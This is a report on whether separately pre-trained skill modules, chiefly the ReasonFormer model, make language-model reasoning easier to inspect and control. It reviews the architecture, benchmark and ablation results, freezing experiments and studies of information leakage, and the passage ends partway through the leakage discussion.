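# Whether separately pre-trained skill modules make language-model reasoning easier to inspect and control

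## Skill modules, and the argument that they make reasoning visible

A skill module is a part of a language model trained to do one kind of reasoning, such as drawing a logical inference, recalling a fact or answering a simple question. The model has a lower part that processes the text, several skill modules above it, and a small network called a router that selects which modules process a given input. Designers build such models partly to raise scores on reasoning tests. This report examines their other hope, that a model divided into named parts will be easier for people to inspect and steer than an undivided one.

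Several papers argue that skill modules can make a model's reasoning easier to inspect or control. In *Disentangling Reasoning Capabilities from Language Models with Compositional Reasoning Transformers*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented ReasonFormer, a model whose modules each learn one named skill in advance. They wrote that its choice of modules on different tasks shows "improved interpretability of decision-making". *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (2022) makes a similar claim for a model that draws on a fixed inventory of skills, because the model learns an explicit hierarchy of tasks based on the skills they need. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) call their modules "interpretable and causally meaningful" and add that a user can steer the model by choosing which modules run. *Modular Machine Learning* (2025) proposes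 modularity as a research programme for language models in general, with transparency and safety among the expected benefits.

This is really several claims at once, and it takes some vocabulary to pull them apart.

### How a language model computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model's layers revise these lists in turn, so the list for "bank" comes to depend on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Nobody has assigned meanings to the individual numbers, and in general nobody can tell what a given number means.

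The layers are nearly always transformer layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. The attention part of each layer moves information between tokens by computing how much every other visible token matters to a given token, then mixing in information from them in that proportion. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Course slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2025) show both parts adding their output to a stream that runs up through the model. A lower layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the top works on the accumulated output of all the layers beneath it.

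Some language models have two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and produces a hidden state for every token. The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, using the encoder's hidden states. ReasonFormer is one of these models, and its skill modules are in the encoder. Many other language models have only a decoder, which uses the same stack to read the input and write the answer.

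A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to transform hidden states, and they are set by training. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of raw text, typically by predicting either the next word or words that the trainers have hidden. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from a much smaller set of examples. Designers of skill modules add a stage between the two, in which each module trains on examples of its own skill. Each module is named after the skill it trained on at this stage. Fine-tuning then changes the module's weights further, unless the designers freeze them. The model is usually not told during fine-tuning which skill a given problem needs.

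### Why ordinary models are hard to see into

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token goes through every layer, and the same weights serve every task, from arithmetic to translation to small talk. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, call such models monolithic and point out that a developer cannot isolate, update or improve one ability without retraining and redeploying the whole system.

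The other obstacle is that a dense model's intermediate results have no labels. A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program gave a wrong answer can pause it midway and look at a variable called "total", but pausing a dense model midway reveals a few thousand unnamed numbers for each token.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides researchers' responses into two kinds. Post-hoc methods apply outside tools to a finished model, such as a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the hidden states. The classifier can show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Intrinsic methods build transparency into the model from the start. For a method to count as intrinsic, the survey requires that the parts people are supposed to understand play a causal role in the computation,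 so that changing them changes the output.

Skill modules pass that test almost by construction, since the model computes its answer using whichever modules the router picks. The survey lists this approach as "explicit modularization" and credits it with "a clear and traceable computational pathway". It also warns that structure does not guarantee meaning, and that an explanation based on the model's own design can look plausible and still misdescribe what the model did.

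### Modules, routers and experts

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines modularity as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected parts of a system and the functions they perform. A designer can guarantee separate parts by dividing the weights into blocks, but still has to find out whether each block has a function of its own.

Besides its modules, a modular network needs a routing function, which selects among them, and an aggregation function, which combines their outputs. Designers can fix the routing by hand or let training set it. Pfeiffer and colleagues also distinguish hard routing, in which each module is either on or off, from soft routing, in which every module runs and a continuous score sets each one's weight. Under soft routing, an inspector can at best tell how much each module contributed to an answer.

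The most common modular language model is the mixture of experts. It replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many parallel networks, called experts. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the router takes a token's hidden state *x* and gives every expert a routing weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. The layer keeps only the *k* experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

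output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₖEₖ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is what the *i*-th chosen expert computes from the hidden state, and pᵢ is its routing weight. Some models also have a few shared experts that run for every token. Suppose a layer has eight experts and *k* is 2. For one token, the router might pick the third expert with weight 0.5 and the seventh with weight 0.3, and the other six would not run. The next token may go to a different pair, and so may the same token one layer up. The routing record is the list of chosen experts and their weights for each token at each layer.

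The experts in a standard mixture of experts don't have to be specialised. Nobody decides what each one should be good at, and training usually includes a term that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly across them, so any specialisation emerges during training. With skill modules, designers try to build specialisation in by choosing and naming a skill first, then training a module to fit it.

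Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a model contributes. They switch the part off, for example by setting its output to zero or preventing the router from choosing it, and compare the model's performance with and without it. If the module named "logic" handles the model's logical reasoning, switching it off should make the model worse at logic problems but leave its performance on everything else about the same.

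### The model in psychology

The division into a reading part and a reasoning part comes from dual-process theory, a family of views about human thought. Gronchi, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control*, describe two kinds of thinking, one fast, automatic and associative, the other slow, effortful and rule-based. Psychologists often call them System 1 and System 2. A standard example is that people tend to accept a syllogism whose conclusion they already believe, and need System 2 to notice when the conclusion does not follow.

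In Zhong and colleagues' model, the representation module, the lower layers that turn text into hidden states, stands for System 1. The reasoning modules above it stand for System 2, and the router stands for the controlled choice of which skill to apply next and when to stop. In their example, a person who wonders what caused a car accident understands the question at once, then recalls a relevant fact, draws an inference and answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrow from neuroscience instead. Their model has one module each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, based on four networks in the human brain.

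The theory of fast and slow thinking is a respectable source of ideas, but it is not evidence about the resulting model, and the theory is itself in dispute. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, report that scholars have challenged the core assumption of two distinct systems, and that some think the differences are a matter of degree. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, research over the past two decades suggests that fast thinking can produce many of the responses that psychologists used to credit to slow thinking. Gronchi and colleagues find no consensus about which brain areas correspond to which system.

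Even if the theory were known to be true, it would still be a theory about people. Calling the bottom nine layers of a network "System 1" does not stop those layers from drawing inferences if doing so lowers the training error.

### What it would take to inspect and to control

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas, and separated three senses in which a model might be transparent. In the strictest sense, a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. In the second, which Lipton calls decomposability, each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. In the third, people understand the training algorithm well enough to predict how it will behave.

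Skill modules don't help a person work through every calculation, since a single module contains millions of weights, and they leave the training algorithm about as mysterious as before. If they make a model transparent, they do it by decomposability, and only coarsely, because the parts with an intuitive explanation are whole modules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still finds interpretability "an ill-defined concept" ten years after Lipton, uses the term decomposability to mean that a person can analyse the components independently. A module might have an intuitive explanation ("this one recalls facts") and still make no sense when studied apart from the other modules.

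In this report, to *inspect* a model's reasoning means to use its modules and the route between them to say correctly what the model computed. Someone who sees the record "facts, then logic, then question answering" might conclude that the model recalled facts and then drew inferences. That conclusion counts as inspection only if the modules did those things on that input, and establishing this takes some check beyond the modules' names.

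To *control* a model is to change one behaviour as intended and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a law firm wants a model to answer only from a contract, so it switches off the module for factual knowledge. Control requires that the model stop using outside facts but still read the contract as well as before. Making the model worse at everything would not count as control, however large the effect.

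### The argument

Put as an argument, the designers' claim runs roughly as follows.

1. *Separation.* The part that reads the text and the modules that reason are separate, and so are the modules from one another.
2. *Specialisation.* Each module does the work that its name describes.
3. *Isolation.* A person can study each module alone and learn what it contributes to the whole.
4. *Selective failure.* Removing a module harms its own skill and spares the others.
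5. *Route.* The routing record shows the reasoning that produced the answer.
6. *Control.* Acting on a module changes the behaviour that belongs to it, as intended, and little else.
7. *Comparison.* All of this is easier than it would be with an ordinary model.

Therefore, building a model from separately pre-trained skill modules makes its reasoning easier to inspect and to control.

The conclusion needs all of these premises. Without specialisation, for instance, the module names in the routing record may not describe what the modules do. If modules don't fail selectively, finding the logic module in the record is only weak evidence that the logic happened there. Each premise can hold partially, and the claim is only that reasoning becomes "easier" to inspect, so a defender need not show that any premise holds perfectly. But a defender does need some reason to accept each one, because they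 can fail independently.

A module can have its own weights, input and output and still do something other than what its name describes. Even when the name is accurate, removing the module may have no visible effect, because another module has learned to do the same work, or it may impair the whole model, because the layers above never learned to work without it. The routing record may list the chosen modules accurately without showing what they contributed. For example, a record that the facts module ran with a weight of 0.7 does not show which fact it supplied or whether the answer depended on it. Engineers may also be able to control the model without knowing what a module computes, if they find by trial that turning it down has a useful effect.

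In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed among the expected benefits of modular software that a programmer could change one module drastically without touching the others, and could study a system one module at a time. Parnas then compared two ways of dividing a small program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line, and prints the results in alphabetical order. The first division had a module for each processing step, such as input, rotation, sorting and output. Although it looked modular, its modules worked on shared tables in memory, and a reader could make sense of the layout of those tables only by knowing how the other modules used them. Parnas judged that this system could be understood only as a whole. The second division hid each design decision, such as how to store the lines, inside a single module,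 and Parnas judged that it avoided this problem.

Skill modules resemble the first division more than the second. They follow the steps of a reasoning process and communicate through hidden states, a shared format that no one designed or documented. Researchers may still be able to study each module separately, but dividing a model into modules is not evidence that they can.

A modular model could be fully open to inspection and still be no easier to inspect or control than an ordinary model. Researchers also have tools for inspecting dense models, and many models now write out their reasoning in plain words before they answer. If these methods give people as much understanding and control with less effort, the modular model's designers would be wrong to call it easier.

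## How ReasonFormer is built and what its experiments show

ReasonFormer is a rebuilt version of T5, an encoder-decoder language model from Google. Zhong and colleagues used the "base" size of T5, which has 248 million parameters, and first reported their results in 2022. The model was small even then and is tiny beside the leading models of 2026, but it is still worth studying for its design and for the experiments that remove parts of that design one at a time.

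### One question through the model

In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, the input is the question of what causes car accidents. ReasonFormer treats every task as turning one text into another, so a template first adds an instruction such as "Please give the answer:" to the question. The representation module, a stack of nine transformer layers, then converts the text into a set of hidden states called H₀.

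Six reasoning modules of three layers each sit above the representation module. Five are named after skills: logic, simple question answering, named-entity recognition, natural language inference and facts. Named-entity recognition means picking out the people, places and other things that a text mentions and labeling each by type. Natural language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The designers added a sixth, "general" module to hold what the five skills have in common.

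The router decides which modules run. It has a transformer layer of its own, T, followed by a small feed-forward network, FFN, that gives each module a score. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If X is the set of hidden states entering a step, the routing weights are

w = softmax(FFN(T(X)))

ReasonFormer routes the whole question at once, whereas a typical mixture of experts routes each token separately. Routing by question keeps the routing record short. With three steps and two active modules per step, the record has six module names and six weights, which a person can read at a glance.

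The sparse version of the model keeps the two modules with the highest weights, and the full version runs all six. Each active module R processes the same hidden states, and the model adds up the weighted results. For step *i*, with *k* modules active,

Hᵢ = w₁R₁(Xᵢ₋₁) + w₂R₂(Xᵢ₋₁) + … + wₖRₖ(Xᵢ₋₁)

At the first step, X₀ is H₀. Suppose the router gives the facts module a weight of 0.6 and the general module 0.4, and that for one of the numbers in the hidden state for "accident", the facts module outputs 2 and the general module outputs −1. The combined number is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, and the next stage receives only the 0.8.

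Modules that run in the same step cannot use each other's results. The ReasonFormer paper gives the example of a person who recalls that alcohol impairs attention and then infers that it leads to accidents. To do the same, ReasonFormer would have to run its facts module in an earlier step than its logic module.

After each step comes the stop gate, Gᵢ, another small feed-forward network. It determines how much the step changes the hidden states:

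Xᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁ + Gᵢ(Hᵢ)

If the gate's output is close to zero, step *i* adds almost nothing to the earlier hidden states. Zhong and colleagues call this stopping "softly". The equation doesn't make the model leave the loop, so a "stopped" model still runs its remaining steps, but they add little. The gate outputs a full set of hidden states rather than a single number that an inspector could read as "stop" or "continue", so anyone who wanted to know where the reasoning ended would have to decide how small a contribution counts as none.

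At the second step, the published equation carries forward H₁, the combined output of the modules in step one, rather than X₁, the result after the first gate. Taken literally, the equation reintroduces the modules' output even if the first gate suppressed it. This may only be a notation error.

Each module uses the same main weights at every step, but every skill has its own adapters for each step. These small networks follow the attention and feed-forward parts of each module layer, and they compress the hidden state to 256 numbers before expanding it again. The word "facts" at steps one and three of a routing record therefore refers to two somewhat different networks.

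After the last step, the decoder uses the final hidden states to generate an answer, such as "alcohol" or "distraction". By then the question has passed through eighteen encoder layers, nine in the representation module and three in each of the three steps, compared with twelve in an ordinary T5-base.

### Training the modules

Zhong and colleagues initialized the representation module with the weights of the bottom nine layers of T5's encoder, and every reasoning module with those of the top three. They kept T5's decoder as it was. The modules for logic and named entities therefore began skill training with identical weights, so any difference between them had to come from the training that followed.

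They then collected a million training examples for each of the five skills.

| Module | Source of the examples | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Books | The missing statement after an expression such as "therefore" |
| Simple question answering | Wikipedia | The answer to a machine-written question about a passage |
| Named entities | Wikipedia links and the Wikidata database | The names in a sentence, or their types |
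| Natural language inference | Two collections of sentence pairs labelled by people | The relation between the two sentences |
| Facts | Wikidata | The missing part of a fact, such as the name of someone's child |

Each training example is labelled with the skill it exercises, and training minimises two losses together. One is the usual loss for predicting the correct output token by token. The other is the skill-routing loss, which penalises the router for giving weight to the wrong modules. For a logic example, the right modules are "logic" and "general", and the other four are wrong. Because the weights must add up to 1, the skill-routing loss is lowest when logic and general get one half each.

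So the general module is used in all five million examples, while each named module is supposed to handle one million. A named module never has to perform its skill alone, because the general module supplies about half of the mixture. The router also has to choose the same skill at all three steps of an example, so this stage doesn't train the model to follow one skill with another. It has to learn any such sequence later, from the tasks.

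ReasonFormer's modules have separate training corpora, but they learn inside one shared model, not as six independent networks. Training on a logic example changes the weights of the logic module, the general module, the router, the representation module beneath them and the decoder that writes the answer. Some of what the model learns from logic examples may therefore end up outside the logic module. Sharing helps all six modules learn to produce hidden states that the same decoder can turn into text. But it also means that a module's name indicates which examples the designers steered towards it, not necessarily where the resulting skill is stored.

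The last stage is fine-tuning on the tasks used for evaluation. Zhong and colleagues dropped the routing loss and kept only the loss on the answer, because nobody has labelled which skills a given reading-comprehension question needs. Training can change the routing in any way that lowers the answer loss, and in the main experiments it can change the modules too. (They also ran a smaller experiment with some parts of the model frozen.) If sending logic questions through the named-entity module happened to improve the answers, nothing in this stage would penalize it.

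### The choice of skills

Zhong and colleagues wanted fundamental skills, meaning ones that many harder problems break down into, for which many training examples already existed or could easily be made. A skill can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Data for named-entity recognition is easy to find, but the skill is not obviously a building block of human reasoning, and the list leaves out arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues call their selection "tentative" and say that some skills may not be fundamental enough or may overlap, as simple question answering may with named-entity recognition.

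"Who founded the company?" shows this overlap, since it is a simple question that asks for a fact and has a named entity as its answer. Wikipedia and Wikidata supply the examples for all three modules.

Logic and natural language inference also overlap, though less obviously. The logic examples come from *LogiGAN*, in which Pi, Zhong and colleagues (2022) set out to improve the logical reasoning of ordinary T5 models. They argue that most reasoning tasks consist of drawing a conclusion from premises or guessing the premises behind a conclusion, and they count natural language inference among these tasks. One of the datasets they use to test logical reasoning is a natural language inference dataset. ReasonFormer gives the two skills separate modules. If a routing record shows that the inference module ran and the logic module did not, the model may still have done logical reasoning.

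The modules' names are also broader than their training data. The logic module's examples come from Pi and colleagues, who searched a collection of books for expressions such as "therefore" and "due to", hid the statement that came next, and trained a model to restore it. They covered only informal reasoning in everyday language, not formal logic. In one example, Bob has decided to lose weight, and the hidden statement is that he decides to go on a diet. Pi and colleagues point out that deciding to exercise would have been just as reasonable. They therefore trained a second network to check whether a statement fits its context, so that the first could get credit for sensible alternatives. ReasonFormer uses the examples without the second network, so its logic module learns to reproduce what the writer wrote.

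The facts module has a similar gap between its description and its training data. The skill is described as memorising commonsense knowledge and understanding daily events, but the training examples are database entries, such as one recording that Nils Wijkmark is a child of Knut Wijkmark. A million of these are unlikely to teach a model much about what happens when people drink and drive.

The logic examples appear to teach more than general practice at filling gaps. Pi and colleagues trained one T5-base model to restore randomly chosen sentences and another to restore only statements that follow logical expressions. Over seven datasets, the original model averaged 49.8, the one trained on random sentences 50.1, and the one trained on logical statements 52.7. The gain was largest on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the score rose from 27.2 to 35.0. Scores also rose on tests of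 dialogue, stories and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Training on one "skill" corpus thus helped on nearly all the tests, which complicates any attempt to find that skill in a single place.

### Scores on eleven datasets

Zhong and colleagues tested ReasonFormer on eleven datasets covering logical reasoning, common sense, reading comprehension, dialogue, inference between sentences, and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several pieces of text. They compared it with plain T5 and with a T5 trained further on the same five million skill examples. They also built a mixture of reasoning modules, which has the same kind of parallel modules on top of the same nine layers but runs them only once and trains without the routing loss. All models except plain T5 had the skill pre-training. The table gives each model's average score, in per cent, and the number of parameters it uses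 for a question.

| Model | Parameters in use (millions) | Average over 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 248 | 54.3 |
| T5 with skill pre-training | 248 | 57.2 |
| Mixture, two modules active | 272 | 57.7 |
| Mixture, all modules active | 357 | 59.2 |
| ReasonFormer, two modules active | 294 | 61.8 |
| ReasonFormer, all modules active | 407 | 62.1 |

ReasonFormer performs best, and model size does not explain its lead, since the sparse version beats the full mixture with fewer parameters. But part of the lead may come from extra computation, because ReasonFormer sends every question through its modules three times, while the mixture does so once.

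ReasonFormer is ahead on every task except the dataset for inference between sentences, where the full mixture scores 69.8, the full ReasonFormer 69.5 and the sparse one 69.6. The paper nevertheless describes ReasonFormer as ahead on every task. It gives a single figure for each score, with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little in either direction.

The sparse and full versions of ReasonFormer also score almost the same, at 61.8 and 62.1. Zhong and colleagues infer that the most essential module plays the key role in solving a problem. The scores would be this close if the router picked the two modules that each question needs, but also if the modules had remained so similar that almost any two would work. Running the model with two randomly chosen modules would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include this test.

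About two fifths of sparse ReasonFormer's total gain over T5 with skill pre-training comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, in which a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short passage. ReasonFormer scores 53.9 on it and T5 with skill pre-training scores 33.7. Without HellaSwag, the average gain falls from 4.6 points to 3.0.

HellaSwag is a poor test of reasoning. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the possible endings without the passage they were supposed to continue. On average, 68 per cent of the models' choices were the same as with the passage. Many of the wrong endings are so badly written or absurd that a model can rule them out without the passage. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 62 per cent right with the passage and 47 per cent without it, compared with 25 per cent from guessing.

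Chizhov and colleagues did not test ReasonFormer, so their results don't prove that it took the same shortcut. But it picks its answers in much the same way as the models they tested, by choosing the option to which it assigns the highest likelihood, and it could have learned the dataset's quirks during fine-tuning. Much of its largest gain could come from getting better at spotting strange sentences. Chizhov and colleagues found a similar weakness in PIQA, another of the eleven datasets, which asks about everyday physical tasks. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 86 per cent on it with the questions and 77 per cent without them.

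Models without modules can also reach some of ReasonFormer's scores. On ReClor, a logical reasoning dataset, the two versions of ReasonFormer score 39.0 and 39.4. Pi and colleagues got 38.8 from an ordinary T5-base by training it to restore logical statements, and 40.2 when they added their judging network. The results are fairly comparable, since both papers report 35.2 for T5 without extra training. However, Pi and colleagues used about three million logic examples, while ReasonFormer used one million.

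The comparison is less exact for reading comprehension. *ProQA* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trained an ordinary T5-base on machine-written questions and answers, and ReasonFormer's question-answering corpus follows the same method. ProQA scores about 73 on both RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. ReasonFormer's best scores are 73.5 on RACE and 70.5 on DREAM. But ProQA used a different input format, and its question-writing models were trained partly on RACE. The ReasonFormer paper does not name the datasets used to train its own question writer, so they may also have included RACE.

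### What each part contributes

Zhong and colleagues ran their ablations on seven of the eleven datasets, with two modules active. Averaging T5's published scores over the same seven datasets makes them comparable with the ablation results.

| Model | Average over 7 datasets |
|---|---|
| T5 | 52.1 |
| T5 with skill pre-training | 55.5 |
| Parallel modules, one step, no routing loss | 55.9 |
| Parallel modules, one step, with routing loss | 57.3 |
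| Parallel modules, three steps, with routing loss, no adapters | 58.8 |
| ReasonFormer | 60.9 |

Skill pre-training contributes most to ReasonFormer's accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues left it out of the complete model, the average score fell by 8.1 points, from 60.9 to 52.8. That is less than a point above plain T5, so the modular structure adds almost no accuracy without this pre-training. Plain T5 gains 3.4 points from the same skill examples, so they help even without modules.

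This ablation removes all five corpora at once, from the representation module and the decoder as well as the reasoning modules, so the 8.1 points are not evidence that the logic module learned logic. Removing one corpus at a time would have been more informative. If removing the logic examples had made ReasonFormer worse only at ReClor, that would at least have linked the corpus to the skill. The results of Pi and colleagues suggest that performance would have fallen on much more than ReClor.

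ReasonFormer scores 3.6 points lower with one step and no adapters than with three steps and adapters. Removing only the adapters lowers the score by 2.1 points, and then cutting the three steps to one lowers it by another 1.5. The adapters make a module behave differently from one step to the next, so more than half of the benefit depends on "facts" or "logic" not referring to quite the same operation each time it appears in the record.

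Repetition and adapters together improve accuracy by 14.2 points on HellaSwag, more than half of the total gain over all seven datasets. They add only 0.5 and 1.3 points on the two multi-hop datasets, whose questions require a model to find one piece of information and use it to find another. If the steps worked like steps in an argument, they should help most with these questions. Perhaps a single pass through the modules was already enough for them, or perhaps the extra layers help with something other than chaining inferences. Either way, the improvement in accuracy is weak support for reading the three steps as a line of reasoning.

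The ablation most relevant to transparency removes the skill-routing loss, because this loss ties each module to its name. Without it, the one-step model's average score falls by 1.4 points. DREAM accounts for nearly half of that drop, and on five of the seven datasets the skill-routing loss improves the score by less than a point. The model without this loss appears to be the mixture from the main comparison, since their scores are almost identical.

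The results show no sign that restricting each module to a skill chosen by people makes the model worse, which is still good news for a designer who wants named modules. Zhong and colleagues go further and conclude that the modules' expertise lets the model distinguish the skills and combine them selectively. But accuracy can improve for other reasons. Without the routing loss, a router may use the same two modules for nearly everything, leaving the others with little training. Any rule that spread the examples evenly would then help, even one that assigned them to modules by the first letter of the text. The right comparison would be a model trained with such an arbitrary rule, which Zhong and colleagues did not include.

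In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) directly studied whether specialisation and accuracy go together. They trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial problems for which they knew the correct division of labour. In the simplest kind of problem, the network receives two numbers and a code that determines which formula to apply to them. A modular network has one module per formula. They measured specialisation without using the network's score on the task, by recording how strongly each module was active for each formula and calculating how far this pattern was from a perfect one-to-one match.

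When the researchers fixed the routing by hand, giving every formula its own module, the networks usually did best, especially if there were many formulas. When the networks had to learn the routing from the task alone, they did not find this perfect division, though their design allowed it. Some modules handled several formulas and others did hardly any work. These networks still tended to do slightly better than undivided ones. With only a few formulas, however, undivided networks often did as well or better.

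Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need an additional push to specialise, which supports ReasonFormer's use of a routing loss. However, ReasonFormer uses this loss only during pre-training. During fine-tuning it learns its routing from the task alone, as did the networks that failed to specialise properly in their study. Those networks started from scratch, whereas ReasonFormer's modules have already been trained towards different skills when fine-tuning begins, so it may be better at keeping its specialisation than those networks were at developing one. Its test scores cannot show whether it does, because a small gain in accuracy could occur with either good or poor specialisation.

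It is also unclear how much the routing loss adds to the complete model, because Zhong and colleagues removed it only from the one-step version. A three-step model trained without it, with the same depth and the same examples but no link between modules and names, might have scored nearly as well as ReasonFormer.

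## What it means to separate representation from reasoning

Zhong and colleagues describe ReasonFormer's representation module and reasoning modules as "decoupled". The argument for skill modules starts from this claim, because someone inspecting the model can study the reasoning modules alone only if the reasoning happens there. But two parts of a network can be separate in at least three ways, and only one of them would justify ignoring the representation module.

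The parts have *separate weights* if they share no parameters. They allow *separate training* if an engineer can train one while holding the other fixed and still get a good model. They do *separate work* if the lower part only puts the text into a usable form and the modules above it do all the reasoning.

ReasonFormer's representation and reasoning modules have separate weights by design. An inspector learns very little from this, because any ordinary twelve-layer model also has separate weights if it is divided above the ninth layer. Zhong and colleagues tested separate training, but their conclusion mentions the "disentangling of representation and reasoning modules", which sounds more like a claim that the modules do different jobs.

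### The freezing experiment

Freezing part of a model means fixing its weights while the rest trains. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned ReasonFormer on a small number of examples from each of six datasets, with nothing frozen, with the reasoning modules frozen, with the representation module frozen, and with both frozen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with plain T5's scores and the score expected from guessing.

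| Dataset | Guessing | T5 | Nothing frozen | Reasoning modules frozen | Representation module frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (logic) | 25 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| RACE (reading) | 25 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| ARC (science) | 25 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| MuTual (dialogue) | 25 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 23.2 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 37.8 |
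| WikiHop (multi-hop) | varies | 18.3 | 26.4 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| Average | | 25.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.2 |
| Weights in training (millions) | | 248 | 294 | 251 | 230 | 188 |

Freezing the reasoning modules does not lower the average score, and freezing the representation module lowers it by 0.4 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the two "can be decoupled in adaptation". This is a reasonable conclusion about separate training. An engineer with little data could freeze either part and save some computation.

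However, the experiment froze less than its labels suggest. With both parts frozen, 188 million of the 294 million weights still train, including the whole decoder. The step-specific adapters probably kept training too. Freezing the representation module's nine layers removes 64 million weights from training, or about 7 million per layer. Freezing two active reasoning modules, which have six layers in total, removes 43 million, also about 7 million per layer, so the frozen weights don't appear to include the adapters. The "frozen" modules could therefore still adjust to the task.

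Several of the scores are also too close to guessing to show much. On ReClor, RACE and ARC, every version of ReasonFormer scores between 28.4 and 31.1, and guessing would give 25. If a model has barely learned a task, freezing part of it can't lower its score much. WikiHop questions vary in their number of options, so there is no single guessing rate, but *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) cites a baseline that involves no learning and scores 38.8, while the best few-shot WikiHop score in the table is 26.9.

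That leaves CommonsenseQA and MuTual. On CommonsenseQA, ReasonFormer scores nearly twice the guessing rate, and freezing hardly changes its score. On MuTual, freezing the reasoning modules lowers the score by 1.6 points and freezing the representation module lowers it by 2.3, but freezing both lowers it by 8.7 and leaves ReasonFormer below plain T5. Because the combined loss is much larger than the 3.9 points the separate losses add up to, either part seems able to learn most of what the other would have learned. If the two parts had different jobs and each had to adapt to the new task in its own way, the two totals should be roughly equal. This is weak evidence against separate work, since it comes from one dataset and apparently one run.

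Ordinary models tolerate freezing as well. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the lower layers of BERT, a twelve-layer encoder with no reasoning modules. With the first nine layers frozen, its accuracy on a large natural language inference dataset fell only from 84.2 to 82.0, though its score on a test of whether sentences are grammatical fell much further, from 58.3 to 47.5. BERT had far more training examples than ReasonFormer had in its few-shot runs, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, Zhong and colleagues needed a T5 with its bottom nine layers frozen as a control to tell whether ReasonFormer's tolerance comes from its modular design or from pre-training.

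### A representation module that already has the answer

Suppose the representation module computes the answer by itself. By its ninth layer, the hidden states for "What causes car accidents?" already encode "alcohol", and the reasoning modules above it only pass this to the decoder.

This model would do well in the freezing experiment. Freezing the reasoning modules would not hurt performance, since they have nothing to learn. Freezing the representation module would hurt it only slightly if that module had learned to find answers during pre-training. With both frozen, only the decoder would have to learn the format of each new task, and performance would drop slightly. An inspector who relied on the routing record would be wrong about where the reasoning took place.

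ReasonFormer's first stop gate adds the skill modules' contribution to H₀, the representation module's output, so anything in H₀ can bypass the skill modules. Training also doesn't discourage the representation module from reasoning, because it reinforces computation in any layer that helps produce the answer.

The extreme version is unlikely to be true of ReasonFormer. Running the modules three times with adapters raised its accuracy, so the upper part probably adds something. But all the results in the table are consistent with a milder version, in which the representation module does much of the reasoning and the modules refine the result.

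### Leakage through hidden states

The thought experiment depends on hidden states carrying more information than their designers intended. Researchers call this information leakage and have measured it in a simpler kind of network, the concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then uses them to predict the species. Researchers hope that a person can read the concepts and know what the decision is based on.

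In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a concept learning model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using concepts that should have been useless for the task. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both was always "no". A classifier given only those values would be right 50 per cent of the time, but their model was right 69 per cent of the time.

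The extra information came through the probabilities. The first network output a number for how much a digit resembled a four, rather than a plain "no", and that number differed between, say, a nine and a zero. The second network learned to use these differences. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first network before the second, and not on the odd-or-even task. Separate training still did not prevent leakage, even though only two numbers passed between the networks.

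Leakage can get much worse when the parts train together, as they do in ReasonFormer. In another experiment, the correct answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had a place for only two. A classifier given the true values of those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because it encoded the third concept in the numbers for the other two.

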